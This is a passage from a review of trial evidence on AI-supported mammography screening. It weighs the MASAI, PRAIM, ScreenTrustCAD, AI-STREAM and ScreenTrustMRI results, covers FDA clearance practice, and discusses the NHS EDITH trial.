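The AI group had clearly more recalls before adjustment and slightly fewer after it. The adjustment is reasonable, but the favourable result on recalls depends on it. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%, which they take as a sign that no bias remained. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check doesn't rule out a bias of ten percentage points, more than half of the 17.6% gain.

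The safety net gives more direct evidence, because it shows radiologists changing their minds. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses made up 12% of all cancers in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have found some of them anyway.

PRAIM gives more reason than MASAI to worry about overdiagnosis. Detection of in situ cancers rose by 67.6%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, and made up more than half of the increase in detected cancers. The 7.8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, took part in PRAIM, whereas Swedish charities and public bodies funded MASAI.

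In ScreenTrustCAD, AI was a third reader alongside two radiologists, so the researchers could calculate which cancers each combination of readers would have found. According to Ciurescu and colleagues' review, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many, with both results noninferior.

Using the same women for every comparison removes differences between groups and makes the estimates more precise. But all three readers assessed every woman's mammograms, so the study can't show how many interval cancers would occur if women were screened by one radiologist and AI alone.

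AI-STREAM is the closest of these studies to American practice, because one radiologist reads each mammogram in the Korean programme. Ciurescu and colleagues report 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. AI might find more cancers in a single-reading programme, but it can't save labour as it did in MASAI because there is no second reading to remove.

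The reviewers also pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found a 22% increase in detection. They warn that "a tight interval around a confounded estimate is still a confounded estimate", since the radiologists who chose AI may differ from those who didn't, and clinics may publish only their successes. These are good reasons for caution, but the reviewers also make a weaker argument, that the larger gains in non-randomised studies are a sign of bias. This relies on a pooled gain of 13% for the three other studies, a figure they advise against using because those studies addressed different questions. MASAI, the only randomised trial among the three, found a larger gain than the non-randomised studies did.

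### Results from later in 2026

British results followed in March. Pickover (2026), in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases*, reported that the Mia system could raise detection by 10.4%. The figure appears to come from the Aberdeen study in which Mia checked the mammograms of women whom double reading had already cleared. An extra check can hardly reduce the number of cancers found, so this gain doesn't show that Mia could safely replace a reader.

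ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, used AI to choose women for MRI, which finds more cancers than mammography but is too expensive to offer everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The AI identified women at high risk whose mammograms had been read as normal. Among them, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who had an MRI as in those who did not (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). This is strong evidence for giving these women an MRI. It is weaker evidence about whether AI selects women better than another method, such as breast density, would, because the AI had selected the women in both groups.

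Researchers are also considering screening in which nobody reads most of the mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only high-risk cases to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Eisemann and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which nobody read the mammograms tagged as normal, which contained 20 of the 1,679 cancers in their AI group. Both results are calculations from completed screening, and every woman in MASAI had at least one human reader.

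### Deaths, later rounds and other systems

None of these studies has shown whether AI prevents deaths. Lång told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". That is a good reason to measure the rate, but MASAI did not establish that it fell.

A trial large enough to measure AI's effect on deaths directly may never happen. According to Cambridge University figures, British screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among 2.1 million women screened. If AI made screening a tenth more effective, it would prevent about 130 more deaths a year, or one for every 16,000 women screened. A trial would need a very large number of women and many years of follow-up to detect that difference.

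MASAI also covered only one screening round, one model of X-ray machine and one version of one AI product. Scores could differ on other machines or with a new version. The 35 Norwegian women whose cancers no longer received the top score from the newer version of Transpara would have had one reader instead of two under MASAI's rules. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience, so the trial provides little evidence about how less experienced radiologists would perform as the only reader.

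### The case for adopting AI now and the case for waiting

Lång argues that the evidence is already sufficient for adoption. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, she says that her team has demonstrated "clinical safety, accuracy and effectiveness" and that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. She considers AI easy to introduce because a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. Gommers and colleagues are slightly more cautious and write that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice".

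Fredrik Strand, the senior author of ScreenTrustCAD, told AuntMinnie in 2023 that "AI now has the ability to assist and replace radiologist reads". The shortage of radiologists is a large part of the argument for adopting AI. Richard Wahl of Washington University in St. Louis, who was not involved in MASAI, told Live Science that some places are lucky to have even one radiologist to read mammograms.

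Those who want more evidence mostly accept MASAI's results but doubt that they apply everywhere. Ciurescu and colleagues support AI as a second reader or for triage in organised screening, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. They want each programme to test a product on its own mammograms first, because AUC varied so much between studies. Their search ended in December 2025, just before MASAI reported its interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, reviewed the final results for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He praised the trial's design and the reduction in workload. He said the trial could change screening programmes "if its effectiveness is confirmed", but noted that it tested one AI system in one country.

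There is good evidence that AI can save labour without a large rise in missed cancers in a programme that already uses double reading and can copy MASAI's set-up. If such a programme waits to adopt AI, its radiologists will keep spending time on second readings that may add little. The evidence is much weaker for programmes that use different mammography machines, a different AI product or single reading.

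It is uncertain how many more cancers England's screening programme would find with AI. If MASAI's gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 applied to the 2.15 million women screened each year, the NHS would find about 3,000 more cancers at screening. The AIMS arbitration study, which used Google's system as the second reader, suggests a gain of about 400, which could be due to chance.

### What regulators and health services ask for

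The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most mammography AI through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Companies usually submit a test of the software on stored mammograms and, if the product helps radiologists interpret images, a reader study on an enriched test set. The FDA doesn't normally require a randomised trial or data on interval cancers. Clearance therefore rests largely on the kind of AUC comparison that made computer-aided detection look useful in the 1990s. Clearance gives a clinic some assurance that the software works on selected cases, but doesn't show that patients will do better with it.

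Reporting standards can make such studies easier to judge. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, covers calibration as well as discrimination. STARD-AI is a similar checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, where readers need to know how researchers chose the cases, the reference standard and the threshold. These checklists improve what researchers disclose, but a fully reported study can still be biased. Ciurescu and colleagues admit that an early draft of their review wrongly described TRIPOD+AI as a tool for assessing bias.

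Only four of the 26 studies in the review were prospective or randomised. Twenty-one named the AI product and its version, but only three described the underlying model. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on accuracy as very low and that of the evidence from MASAI as moderate.

The NHS will change its screening only if its own trial shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current method. The trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began recruiting in Cambridge on November 23, 2026. It has £10 million of public funding and will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on Cambridge University's announcement. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram.

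Faisal (2026), in *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, reports that the AI will act as the second reader and that women will take part unless they opt out. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

EDITH could be large enough to answer the question that MASAI left open. Women in England wait three years between screens, so they have more interval cancers, about 3.1 per 1,000 in earlier NHS data. If the trial compares two equal groups, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. Recruitment should take three years, and the last women to join will need three more years of follow-up, so a full count of interval cancers is unlikely before late 2032.
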